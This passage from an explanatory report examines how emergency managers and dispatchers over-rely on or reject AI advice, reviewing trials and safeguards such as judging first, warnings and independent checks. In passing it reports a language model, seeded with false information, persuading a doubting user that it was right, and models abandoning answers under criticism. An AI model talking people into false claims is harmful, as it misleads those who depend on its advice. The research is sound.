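If the manager never abandons a right answer that the AI confirms, the manager used right advice to correct 135 of the 180 wrong first answers, so relative AI reliance is 75%. If wrong advice never leads the manager to a right answer by accident, the manager kept 40 of 80 right first answers despite wrong advice, so relative self-reliance is 50%. The traditional approach would report 60 cases of over-reliance, although in 20 of them the manager was wrong before seeing any advice.

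Both measures are necessary because someone who always obeys the AI scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. The West Point figure for people who did not switch apparently included many who already agreed with the AI. Counting only wrong first answers avoids this flaw.

Few control rooms could calculate these measures from their records, because staff usually see the AI's recommendation before anyone has recorded a first answer. The experiments also differ from a real crisis. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 used lay participants, often paid online workers, and that seven used a simulated AI. Lay participants have little to lose from a wrong answer and no professional knowledge to check the advice against, so the measures are more useful to an emergency agency than the scores reported so far.

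### What pairs achieve on average

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest comparison of people, AI and the two together. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare results across different tasks, it used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the scores. If scores in a flood exercise had a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.64 would mean a gain of 6.4 points.

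| Comparison | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – where the person alone was better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – where the AI alone was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| – in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

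People usually did better with AI advice than without it, but the pair usually did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The gain over the unaided manager matters most to a town that would never let software order an evacuation by itself. If the town could safely automate a task, such as sorting satellite images, it should also ask whether adding a person makes the result worse.

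In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, and in creation tasks they did open-ended work such as writing. Deciding whether to evacuate is closer to a decision task, and drafting the public warning is closer to a creation task. The gain in creation tasks is uncertain because it rests on only 34 results, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

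Two tasks from one series of experiments show why it matters whether people or the AI perform better alone. The AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The formula for the pair's accuracy supports this for the birds. For the pair to reach 90%, people had to be right in at least 63% of the cases where the AI was wrong, even if they were right every time the AI was right. With the hotel reviews, people were barely better than chance, so they had little basis for choosing which advice to reject.

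The results varied widely between experiments, so the averages are poor predictors for any one system. AI has also improved greatly since 2023 and would now outperform people on more of these tasks. If the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found holds, people should now gain more from AI advice but find it harder to improve on the AI's own answer.

### Whether people can learn when to trust it

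The experiments may have given people too little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. In a typical study, people made about 30 decisions in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether they were right. Only ten of the 74 papers included conditions where people learned the correct answer after each decision.

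The pair did slightly better than the better of the two alone when people received this feedback (g = +0.12) and slightly worse when they did not (g = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger in studies where the AI explained its advice. In those studies, the average was +0.30 with feedback, although that estimate is also uncertain, and −0.31 without it, which is clearly negative. Explanations may persuade people to trust the AI's advice until they see how often it is wrong.

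This evidence is only correlational, because no study varied whether people received feedback. The studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways, such as using easier tasks. But in three studies with records of every decision, Berger and colleagues found that when the task gave people informative signals, they learned to follow an AI that was better than they were.

Evacuations provide few such signals because they are rare and their results are ambiguous. If the manager evacuates and the levee holds, nobody learns whether it would also have held against a slightly higher river.

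Berger and colleagues also point out that a person and an AI do well together when a formula combines their independent judgements. The person does not see the AI's advice first, so it cannot sway them. An agency might do this to estimate the peak water level, but it is harder to average a decision to evacuate with a decision to wait.

### Alerts for cardiac arrest in Copenhagen

When someone's heart stops, the emergency dispatcher has to recognise it from the caller's description and explain how to give CPR. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of an AI that analysed live emergency calls in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019. The AI recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second and could display an alert on the dispatcher's main screen once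 that probability passed a threshold.

The AI was better than the dispatchers at catching arrests. Over 169,049 calls, it detected 85.0% of the confirmed cases and they detected 77.5%. Whenever it suspected an arrest, a computer decided at random whether to show the alert or hide it. The researchers then compared the calls that had turned out to be real arrests:

| | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) |
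|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.72 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The alert appeared about 20 seconds before the average dispatcher recognised the arrest, but showing it to dispatchers did not save time.

This is partly because there was little room to improve. The comparison covered only cardiac arrests that the AI had flagged, and dispatchers who saw no alert already recognised 90.5% of those. The largest possible gain was therefore 9.5 percentage points, but the researchers had sized the trial to detect a difference of ten. The result is compatible with no effect and with a gain of up to about seven points, so it doesn't prove that the alerts were useless.

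False alarms probably mattered too. Only 17.8% of the AI's alerts were real arrests, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' own suspicions. A dispatcher who had learned that four out of five alerts were false had some reason to keep listening to the caller instead of acting at once. The tool also gave no reason for its alerts, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence* notes, so the dispatcher could not tell whether an alert reflected something important or a misrecognized word.

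Whether dispatchers should have followed every alert depends on how many ambulances are available. According to Blomberg and colleagues, following every alert would have identified 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, about 28 for each additional arrest. That would have increased such dispatches by only 2.7%, which might be worthwhile in a city with ambulances to spare. When every ambulance is busy, however, an extra dispatch could take one that another patient needs.

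Better recognition alone would not have solved the whole problem, because dispatchers who had alerts recognised 93% of the cardiac arrests but started CPR instructions in only 65%. An AI that improves one step of a response can have little effect on the outcome if people do not carry out the next step.

### Dispatch trials and studies since 2025

A Swedish trial produced a more encouraging result on a different problem: deciding which of two or more waiting patients with lower-priority calls should get the next free ambulance. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, tested an AI that marked the patient it rated as most at risk. Dispatchers could follow the suggestion or choose another patient. Crews then measured each patient's vital signs, and a choice counted as correct if no other patient in the comparison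 had a worse vital-signs score.

Across 1,245 such situations, dispatchers with the AI chose correctly in 68.3% of cases and dispatchers without it in 62.5%. Random choices would have been correct in 55.7%, so the AI nearly doubled the dispatchers' advantage over chance. The result is fragile, however. The researchers collected fewer than the 1,500 situations they had planned, and they report that changing only the random numbers used to fill in missing data could determine whether the difference was statistically significant.

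Dispatchers followed the AI's suggestion 80.9% of the time. An analysis that the researchers added later estimated that always following it would have made 72.2% of choices correct, 3.9 percentage points more than the dispatchers achieved. Because dispatchers overruled the AI in only about a fifth of cases, this means the AI's choice was right about 20 percentage points more often than theirs in those cases. This may exaggerate the AI's advantage, because crews took measurements from waiting patients later than from the patient who got the first ambulance. If a waiting patient became sicker in the meantime, the dispatcher's choice would look worse.

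The dispatchers also followed the AI's advice almost equally often whether the display showed high or low confidence. They followed it in 81.7% of high-confidence cases and 80.3% of low-confidence cases, although its choices were right 78.5% of the time at high confidence and 67.4% at low confidence.

Stroke detection is another promising use, because people and AI may miss different cases. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on recorded calls in Norway, together with patients' medical histories. The model flagged nine of 14 strokes that operators had missed, and correctly ruled out stroke in nine of 41 calls that operators had wrongly treated as strokes. If operators could tell which of the model's answers to accept, they might do better with the model than either would alone. But no operator used the model during a call,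 and 55 cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

The Norwegian model also raised many false alarms, flagging about 20% of the calls that did not involve a stroke. If one call in 100 involved a stroke, only about one flag in 26 would be correct, and operators might come to treat its alerts much as the Copenhagen dispatchers treated theirs.

Trials like those in Copenhagen and Sweden are rare. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found 18 studies of AI in emergency dispatch published since January 2021, and only these two were randomised trials. They rated the Swedish trial at high risk of bias and had some concerns about the Danish one. Eleven other studies developed a model and tested it on past data, but none tested it on independent data from elsewhere or checked its calibration.

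The effect of advice may also depend on the point in the work at which it arrives. Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026), in *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, observed a Welsh control room where two people monitor nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day and send specialist teams to about 15 incidents. Most communication was between those two, who gave each other updates without being asked. An alert on one person's screen could interrupt this exchange or never be shared with the other person. Wilson and colleagues identified three decision steps and judged the earliest to be the best place for unobtrusive help, though nobody has yet built and tested such a tool there.

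### Why people reject good advice

False alarms are one cause of algorithm aversion. A person remembers sending an ambulance to someone who had only fainted, but may never hear about the cardiac arrest that the AI caught and they missed. Another cause is confidence in one's own ability, which Raees and Papangelis list among the causes of under-reliance, along with the belief that a system's advice is inferior. Such confidence is reasonable in someone who is better than the AI, like the people identifying birds, but it leads to worse decisions when the AI is more accurate.

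Professionals may also have practical reasons for not following AI advice. In *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 American emergency medical clinicians, who worried about unreliable technology, legal and privacy problems, lost autonomy, and tools that would slow them down or fail to account for the context of a case. Someone who expects to be blamed for a bad outcome may prefer a mistake they can explain over one they made by following software. That preference can make their decisions less accurate even if they believe the software is better.

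Familiarity does not necessarily remove the reluctance. In the Swedish trial, which lasted almost four years, dispatchers' willingness to follow the AI did not clearly change over time. Blomberg and colleagues wrote that they should have given the Copenhagen dispatchers more training, but their trial can't show whether that would have changed the result.

### Whether people should be able to overrule a reliable system

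If an AI is right more often than its supervisor, and the supervisor can't tell which of its answers are wrong, overruling it will lower accuracy on average. The Swedish overrides and the fake hotel reviews both fit this argument. UC San Diego's *AI Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* describes an early study that compared an AI's instructions with those of the dispatchers it would advise. The study used 12 real emergency calls, which is far too few to establish how the AI would handle unusual ones.

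The manager from the start of the section shows how the argument gains force as a system improves. With r at 0.95 and w at 0.40, these are the effects of the manager's involvement over 1,000 decisions:

| AI alone | Wrong advice the manager corrects | Right advice the manager spoils | Net effect on right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4 | 50 | −46 |
| 90% | 40 | 45 | −5 |
| 60% | 160 | 30 | +130 |

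When the software is right 99% of the time, the manager changes about 12 right answers to wrong ones for every wrong answer they correct. If a task recurs daily and somebody records the outcomes, an agency could measure this and would have a good case for letting the software decide.

The main reply is that a system that was reliable in past events may not be reliable in a new one. The 99% is an average over past events, and accuracy can fall sharply when an event differs from the training data. If accuracy fell to 60%, the same manager with the same habits would add 130 right decisions. The manager's own judgement would probably suffer in an unfamiliar event too, but at that level of AI accuracy their involvement would still help as long as they ended up right in more than 7.5% of the cases where the AI was wrong.

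Whether the manager should be able to overrule the AI depends on how often unfamiliar events occur. If the AI is right 90% of the time in familiar events and 60% in unfamiliar ones, letting the manager overrule it gives better results on average once more than about one event in 27 is unfamiliar. If it is right 99% of the time in familiar events, the threshold rises to about one in four. Few ambulance calls are unfamiliar in this sense, but a large share of real crises may be.

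Even stable settings change. During the Swedish trial, Spangler and colleagues retrained their model after early signs that its performance might be declining. Technical failures are a more basic reason to keep people capable of deciding. In Copenhagen, the AI processed only about three quarters of the calls because a server was overloaded.

Defenders of automation can answer that people are too ready to see an event as exceptional. A manager who thinks every flood is different will also overrule the software on ordinary nights, and lose accuracy each time. Overruling the software is most useful when managers do it selectively, for instance because the river is rising without rain or a patrol has found a wet patch that is missing from the software's data.

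## Which safeguards reduce over-reliance

Safeguards against over-reliance try to help managers notice when software is wrong, so that they overrule it only then. These safeguards change when the advice appears, what it contains, how users train or who else checks it. If an experiment tests a safeguard using only wrong advice, the safeguard can look successful even if it just made people reject more advice of every kind, including correct advice.

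### Judging before seeing the advice

Most decision support systems show their recommendation first and leave a person to confirm or change it. RisCanvi, which rates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend, works this way. Officials change its rating 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rated as high risk went on to reoffend. A second person must validate any change, which makes it easier to agree with the rating.

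Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether people do better if they commit to a judgement first. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain each read three criminal cases with seven witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence, and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI gave its own rating, which matched the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group judged each case before seeing the AI's rating, and the other group saw the rating first. These are the results for the third case:

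| | Judged first (74 people) | Saw the AI first (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right when judging without the AI on screen | 49 (66%) | 28 (37%) |
| Right when confirming or changing the AI's rating | 32 (43%) | 26 (34%) |
| Adopted the AI's wrong rating | 10 (14%) | 15 (20%) |

People who had not yet seen the wrong rating judged far better than people who had. Most of that advantage disappeared once they saw the rating, even though they had already committed to an answer, and the remaining gap of nine percentage points could easily be due to chance.

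Few people adopted the AI's wrong rating. In the group that judged first, 32 people ended up choosing "medium", the same number as gave the right answer. The AI's mistake made them unsure more often than it convinced them. In a flood, that uncertainty could do as much harm as agreeing with the wrong rating, because a manager who is unsure whether to evacuate will probably wait.

The second experiment had 260 Spanish speakers, clearer witness statements and nine cases, three of them with wrong advice. Participants now rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When the witness statements pointed to innocence, those who judged before seeing the wrong advice gave an average rating of 18, compared with 28 for those who had already seen it. When the statements pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. Yet once both groups could see the advice, 31% of those who had judged first and 30%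 of the others got all three cases with wrong advice right.

Agudo and colleagues describe a more favourable result from an experiment by Green and Chen, in which people estimated the chance that defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. People were most accurate when they made their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's and then revised theirs.

Asking people to record a judgement before they see the AI's may help more by revealing disagreements than by protecting them from the AI's influence. Agudo and colleagues propose that a person should decide first, the AI should then give a second opinion, and a third party should settle any disagreement. Suppose a manager is right in 80% of decisions between two options and the software in 90%, and their errors are independent. Over 1,000 decisions, they would disagree 260 times. By reviewing only those cases, the third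 party would see 80 of the software's 100 mistakes. When the manager and the software agree, both are wrong less than 3% of the time.

A manager can write their own judgement, such as "evacuate now", on a whiteboard before opening the software's recommendation. This takes less than a minute, so it would be practical in a crisis room. The agency can later use these first judgements to measure whether managers relied on the software appropriately. The benefit shrinks if the manager and the software use the same information. If both rely on a jammed gauge, for example, they will agree and nobody will call a third person to check.

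### Making people stop and think

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts quick acceptance of advice and makes the user think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, brought forcing functions to AI advice. The analysis covered 199 people, recruited online, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some people saw each suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others had one of three forcing functions: a 30-second wait, a button they had to press to see the advice, or a requirement to answer first and then revise.

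| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing functions more than tripled the share of right answers, but people using them still did much worse than people with no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a delay to a button.

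Total accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that forcing functions also made people less accurate when the AI was right. The averages imply that in those cases people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with a forcing function. This five-point difference is a rough calculation and may be due to chance, but if the figures are accurate, forcing functions improve overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. A town with reliable software would do better to use them for a few decisions where a mistake would be disastrous than for every recommendation.

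The time a safeguard takes also affects where it is suitable. A 30-second wait before an evacuation decision is trivial, but 30 seconds on each of 40 dispatch recommendations adds up to 20 minutes. Showing advice only on request takes almost no time, but it would be dangerous for alarms, because a manager who didn't ask wouldn't learn that a levee sensor had gone off.

When the AI was wrong, forcing functions clearly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work, but the gain for others was small and could have been chance. Across all the designs, people tended to do worse on wrong advice with the systems they preferred and trusted most, so an agency that chooses an interface by staff preference may choose badly. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, expects professionals in high-stakes work to tolerate the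 extra effort better than ordinary consumers do.

Later evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on tools that warn people about manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues with 373 people, in which three forcing designs failed to protect participants from biased AI advice about mental-health emergencies. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models in decisions, cites work suggesting that forcing functions can make automation bias worse. It mentions the danger of alert fatigue among physicians, who stop paying attention after too many interruptions.

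A pause helps only if people use it to consult another source. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) analysed how 77 people worked with a language model after researchers had added plausible false information to it. In a quiz, nine people who relied heavily on the model paused for a long time before typing to it. Some had sensed that something was wrong, but they took their doubts back to the model instead of checking elsewhere. One participant explained the reasons for disagreeing and reported that the model "convinced me". A manager who doubts the software's advice to wait should therefore call the levee patrol before asking the software to justify the advice.

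Another common proposal is to require a written reason. None of the three designs in *To Trust or to Think* included this requirement, so the paper's results can't show whether it works. A manager in a hurry could also copy the software's own reason. A better prompt would require something the recommendation doesn't supply, such as one observation that would make waiting unsafe.

### Explanations and confidence scores

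Explanations often lead people to accept advice whether it is good or bad, instead of helping them find the flaws in bad advice. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a paper on how people use language models, cites an experiment in which explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong recommendations without making the person and the AI together more accurate. Riva argues in *Communications of the ACM* that explanations give people an illusion of understanding. Steyvers and colleagues, cited in *Who Does What?*, found that explanations led people to overestimate how accurate a language model's answers were.

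In the briefing based on the 2014 evacuation plan, for example, the reasoning is clear and the arithmetic is correct, so studying the explanation more closely would not reveal that the plan is out of date.

Explanations are better at reducing over-reliance when they make the advice easier to check than to work out from scratch. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only under that condition. Microsoft (2024), in a review of about 50 papers, also reports that explanations designed for verification help. In the flood briefing, "evacuation time: from the 2014 plan" would help more than another paragraph of argument, because the manager could spot the old date in seconds.

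*Is That Clear?* cites evidence that explanations and sources can make people less willing to ask follow-up questions. It also cites a study in which people became better at spotting flawed claims when questions prompted them to reason about a model's answer. A briefing might therefore end by asking the manager which assumption would do the most damage if it were wrong.

Both *Is That Clear?* and Microsoft report that people rely less on a language model's answer when it expresses uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but". This is an improvement only if the model is more likely to express doubt when its answer is wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong and the model expresses doubt about 20. If those 20 include eight of the wrong answers, a manager who checks only the doubtful ones will find most of the errors. If the model expresses doubt at random, the manager will find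 about two.

Confidence scores seem to be easy to ignore. In *To Trust or to Think*, people given immediate advice with an explanation did not do significantly better when the AI also displayed its confidence whenever it was uncertain. The Swedish ambulance dispatchers likewise followed high-confidence and low-confidence advice almost equally often. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a system that explains alternative answers when its confidence is low. A crisis manager, for example, would then see the case for evacuating beside the case for waiting.

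Managers can read a displayed confidence score in seconds, but in a new kind of flood, a poorly calibrated score could lead them to focus on the wrong places.

### Warnings and training

A one-sentence warning can reduce over-reliance, at least for a short time. In three experiments reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to classify images of invented tissue samples by whether they contained more dark or light cells. A simulated AI labelled 50 of 60 samples correctly but mislabelled all ten of one type. People then classified 25 more samples without it.

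The first experiment had 175 students. The researchers told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told another that 80% were correct, and gave the third no figure. The table shows how often each group misclassified the type of sample that the AI got wrong:

| What people heard about the AI | Errors with the AI | Errors after losing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
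| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| No figure | 29% | 19% |

The groups differed most clearly in the second half of the AI-assisted task, when people given no accuracy figure followed wrong advice more and more often while the "20% wrong" group stayed cautious. The difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant, so the evidence for stating the error rate instead of the success rate is only suggestive. The warning did not noticeably reduce accuracy on samples where the AI was right, which is an advantage over forcing functions.

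People who received no figure followed the AI most, even though they later estimated its error rate more accurately than either informed group (22%, against a true rate of 17%). Knowing roughly how often a system fails is evidently not enough if nothing prompts people to act on that knowledge during the task.

A general warning also reduced the errors caused by the AI, but did not eliminate them. In the second experiment, 198 people read that AI can reduce human error, and half of them also read that it can be biased and make mistakes. On the samples the AI got wrong, the warned group made errors about 17% of the time and the other group about 30%. After the AI was removed, the rates were about 14% and 28%. In the third experiment, warned people still made more errors than people who had never had the AI's help.

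Such a warning takes only seconds to read, but these experiments were short, and the second took participants about 14 minutes. A duty officer who sees the same banner on every shift for three years may stop noticing it. Changing the warning to name a current weakness, such as "no sensor covers the north bend", would at least give the officer something new to read.

The content of a warning also matters. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which people chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Telling people that the system could make errors led them to check its information more thoroughly, but reminding them of their responsibility for the decision did not. More thorough checking was associated with better choices of applicant. Explaining to emergency managers how the software fails may therefore help more than reminding them that they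 will be held responsible.

Experiencing a failure may be more convincing than reading about one. Kupfer and colleagues summarise experiments in which people supervised a simulated industrial process. Those who had seen the automated aid make mistakes during training later relied on it less. For the river town, training could include a search that returns the outdated plan and a display that freezes without warning, so that officers learn what each failure looks like.

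Failure training can go too far, because a bad first impression can make people too reluctant to use an AI, as Vicente and Matute point out. Trainers can guard against this by mixing failures with cases where the software is right and the officer's instinct is wrong. Teaching flight crews about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, so officers also need practice at noticing when the software fails to raise an alarm.

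Training can also address the biases people bring to the software. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, studied 71 of the analysts who assess national risks for one European country and compared them with 116 master's students. The 56 analysts who completed both tests made up 50% to 60% of all such analysts in that country.

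Some of the test questions asked people which evidence they would examine to test a rule. For example, a single levee that held despite a wet patch would disprove the rule "every levee with a wet patch fails", so examining levees that held can test it. Someone with confirmation bias would mostly examine levees that failed, which can't disprove the rule because they fit it whether or not they had a wet patch.

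The training took about 40 minutes and included a 15-minute lecture and a group exercise modelled on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Analysts showed less confirmation bias than students before the training. Both groups improved by similar amounts, but neither eliminated the bias. Nobody took both tests without the training, so some of the improvement could have come from practice with similar questions. The second test immediately followed the training, so it is unclear how long the effect lasts.

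The experiment did not test reliance on AI. An analyst who looks for contrary evidence would plausibly also check a machine's recommendation more critically, but that still needs to be shown. The 40 minutes are at least easy to spare, because they come long before the flood.

### Dissent and independent sources

A second analyst could be assigned to argue against the system's recommendation. Adding a person is not enough by itself, since two-person flight crews made as many automation bias errors as people working alone. The second analyst needs a different task or different information from the manager. For example, if the system recommends waiting, the analyst could skip the briefing and spend five minutes looking for a reason why waiting would be unsafe while the manager reads it.

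A language model can argue against a recommendation in seconds, and Microsoft reports that AI self-critiques help to reduce over-reliance. But a model told to object will object to good advice too, so an objection alone is no evidence that the recommendation is wrong. Someone has to check its content. A manager can verify "the evacuation time comes from a superseded plan" in seconds, but checking "the flood model may underestimate the peak" would take far longer than the manager has.

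If a model backs down when another model challenges it, that is not strong evidence that its first answer was wrong. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) describes experiments in which a language model answered a question, received an answer attributed to another model, and then answered again. Models were too confident in their first choices and not confident enough under criticism. In a flood, a model that changes its advice from "wait" to "evacuate" after a challenge may be reacting more to the challenge than to any new fact about the river.

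A second model trained on largely the same data may also share the first one's errors, even if a different company built it. Suppose each is wrong in 100 of 1,000 two-way decisions:

| | Independent errors | 60 of the 100 errors in common |
|---|---|---|
| First model's errors that the second contradicts | 90 | 40 |
| Chance that they are wrong when they agree | 1.2% | 6.5% |

When the two models share errors, the second model's agreement lowers the chance of a mistake only from 10% to 6.5%. An agency could measure the overlap in their errors by running both models on old cases with known outcomes, though the overlap might be different in a new kind of event. Ibrahim and colleagues warn of a similar problem when several organisations buy the same system.

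The best check on decision-support software is a source that would still be right if the software were wrong. For example, if a river gauge jams, a manager can learn more about the water level from a bridge camera than from a second model that uses the same gauge.

Independent sources are also the most promising protection against omission errors. Judging first, waiting and demanding an explanation only help when the system makes a recommendation, and a system that fails silently makes none. A simple remedy is to check an independent source at fixed intervals, for instance by reading the painted staff every 15 minutes even if no alarm has sounded. If the water level changes by 20 centimetres an hour, a jammed gauge would be at most five centimetres out at the next check, though people might miss so small a difference.

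There is little evidence for machine dissent. None of the experiments described here compared crisis professionals' decisions with and without a dissenting model. The argument for independent sources rests mainly on probability, and it is sound if the sources are in fact independent.

### Keeping people practised

Any safeguard that refers a decision to a person depends on that person still being able to make it. Since supervising a task can erode the skill to perform it, agencies have to provide practice. For example, on a night of ordinary high water, an officer could forecast the river level by hand before looking at the software's forecast. This would take perhaps half an hour, at a time when no decision depends on the result, and by morning the officer could compare both forecasts with the actual level.

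The only direct evidence for such manual periods is that they help people retain skills in automated tasks. However, Vicente and Matute found that people kept making the AI's characteristic mistake after they stopped receiving its help. Working without the software may therefore reveal habits that officers have picked up from it but not correct them, so officers also need to find out which of their answers were wrong.

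Exercises can provide that feedback, which real evacuations seldom do. A useful programme would include at least three kinds of failure. Switching the software off tests whether staff can take over, planting a wrong recommendation tests for commission errors, and freezing a gauge without an alarm tests for omission errors. Some recommendations should be right but surprising, so that staff can't score well by rejecting everything.

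A single exercise is a poor measure of an individual officer, because someone who normally catches only half of planted errors has a one in eight chance of catching all three planted in one evening. Combining results from several officers and exercises would give the agency a better idea of which failures its staff tend to miss.

Giving part of the task back to staff keeps them in practice during real work. In *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, by Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 90 people decided whether to land a probe on Mars. Some saw only the proposed flight path, while others first examined satellite positions, dust storms and the angle of entry. Before seeing the AI's advice, people without the extra data mostly made decisions that matched it in 60% to 85% of cases, compared with 80% to 95% for those with the data.

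Srivastava and colleagues conclude that working through the data reduced over-reliance, because people who had done so switched to the AI's answer less often. But the AI was always right, so switching to its answer was always correct. The experiment, which also had no time limit, supports the narrower claim that people judge better when they have examined the situation themselves.

Software can also leave the decision to people by describing the situation without recommending an action. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental-health emergencies. Recommendations from a biased AI made their decisions biased. When the same AI only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions stayed as unbiased as they had been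 without it.

This result is among the most relevant for a crisis room because the study dealt with emergencies and included professionals. It is also consistent with the finding that people stay more aware when automation leaves the choice of action to them. But *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on who can answer for decisions made with AI, cautions that descriptions are not neutral either. A display that flags "frail residents at risk from transport" but has no flag for seepage steers people towards waiting, even though it doesn't recommend it.

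### Choosing for the time available

Suppose that at 9.15 the river town's software recommends waiting, and the manager has until 9.30 to order an evacuation. Within two minutes, the manager could write down a judgement before reading the advice, look at the bridge camera and check the date of the plan, while a colleague radios the patrol. That leaves more than ten minutes to resolve any disagreement with the software, but not enough to audit a flood simulation. If the disagreement remains at 9.30, the manager has to decide whether an unnecessary evacuation would be worse than failing to evacuate before a flood.

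In the table, the 30-second delay and the 40-minute training come from the experiments, and the other times are rough estimates.

| Safeguard | Error it addresses | Strength of evidence | Time cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the advice | Commission errors | Mixed; better first judgements, but little protection once wrong advice appears | Under a minute |
| Delay or advice on request | Commission errors | Moderate in one online experiment, mixed since | 30 seconds for the delay, almost none for the button |
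| Explanations that show sources and dates | Commission errors | Moderate, if checking is easy | Seconds to a few minutes |
| Stated uncertainty | Accepting doubtful answers | Moderate for words, weak for numbers | Seconds |
| Warning about AI errors | Commission errors and learned bias | Good in short experiments, unknown over months | Seconds |
| Training with system failures | Complacency | Moderate, mostly from simulations | Hours, before a crisis |
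| Training about confirmation bias | One-sided search for evidence | One before-and-after study, with no test of reliance on AI | 40 minutes, before a crisis |
| Analyst or model told to dissent | Commission errors | Weak | Seconds to ten minutes, plus checking |
| Independent source, checked by the clock | Omission and commission errors | Strong in principle, little direct testing | Ten seconds for a camera, longer for a patrol |
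| Manual periods and exercises without AI | Loss of skill and slow takeover | Limited and mostly indirect | Hours, before a crisis |
| Description instead of recommendation | Commission errors and biased advice | One large experiment on emergencies | The time it takes to decide unaided |

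## What organisations and the law require of the people in charge

A duty officer can compare the gauge with the bridge camera only if the agency allows time for it. The agency decides how many people work at night, whether the software sends warnings automatically or waits for approval, and how often staff practise without the software. These decisions affect how much people rely on the software, and the European Union has begun to regulate some of them.

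### How two armed services used similar weapons

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide missiles to shoot them down. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compared them for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Either system can leave identification to people, pick out a threat and wait for an operator to fire, or fire by itself unless someone stops it. The two services used these options very differently:

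| | Army, Patriot | Navy, AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | React quickly and trust the system | Prefer the judgement of sailors |
| Default | Automatic engagement, under 2002 guidance | Several qualified sailors identify a contact, even when the system could do it alone |
| Training | Rote drills, according to critics | Warnings that identification equipment can fail |

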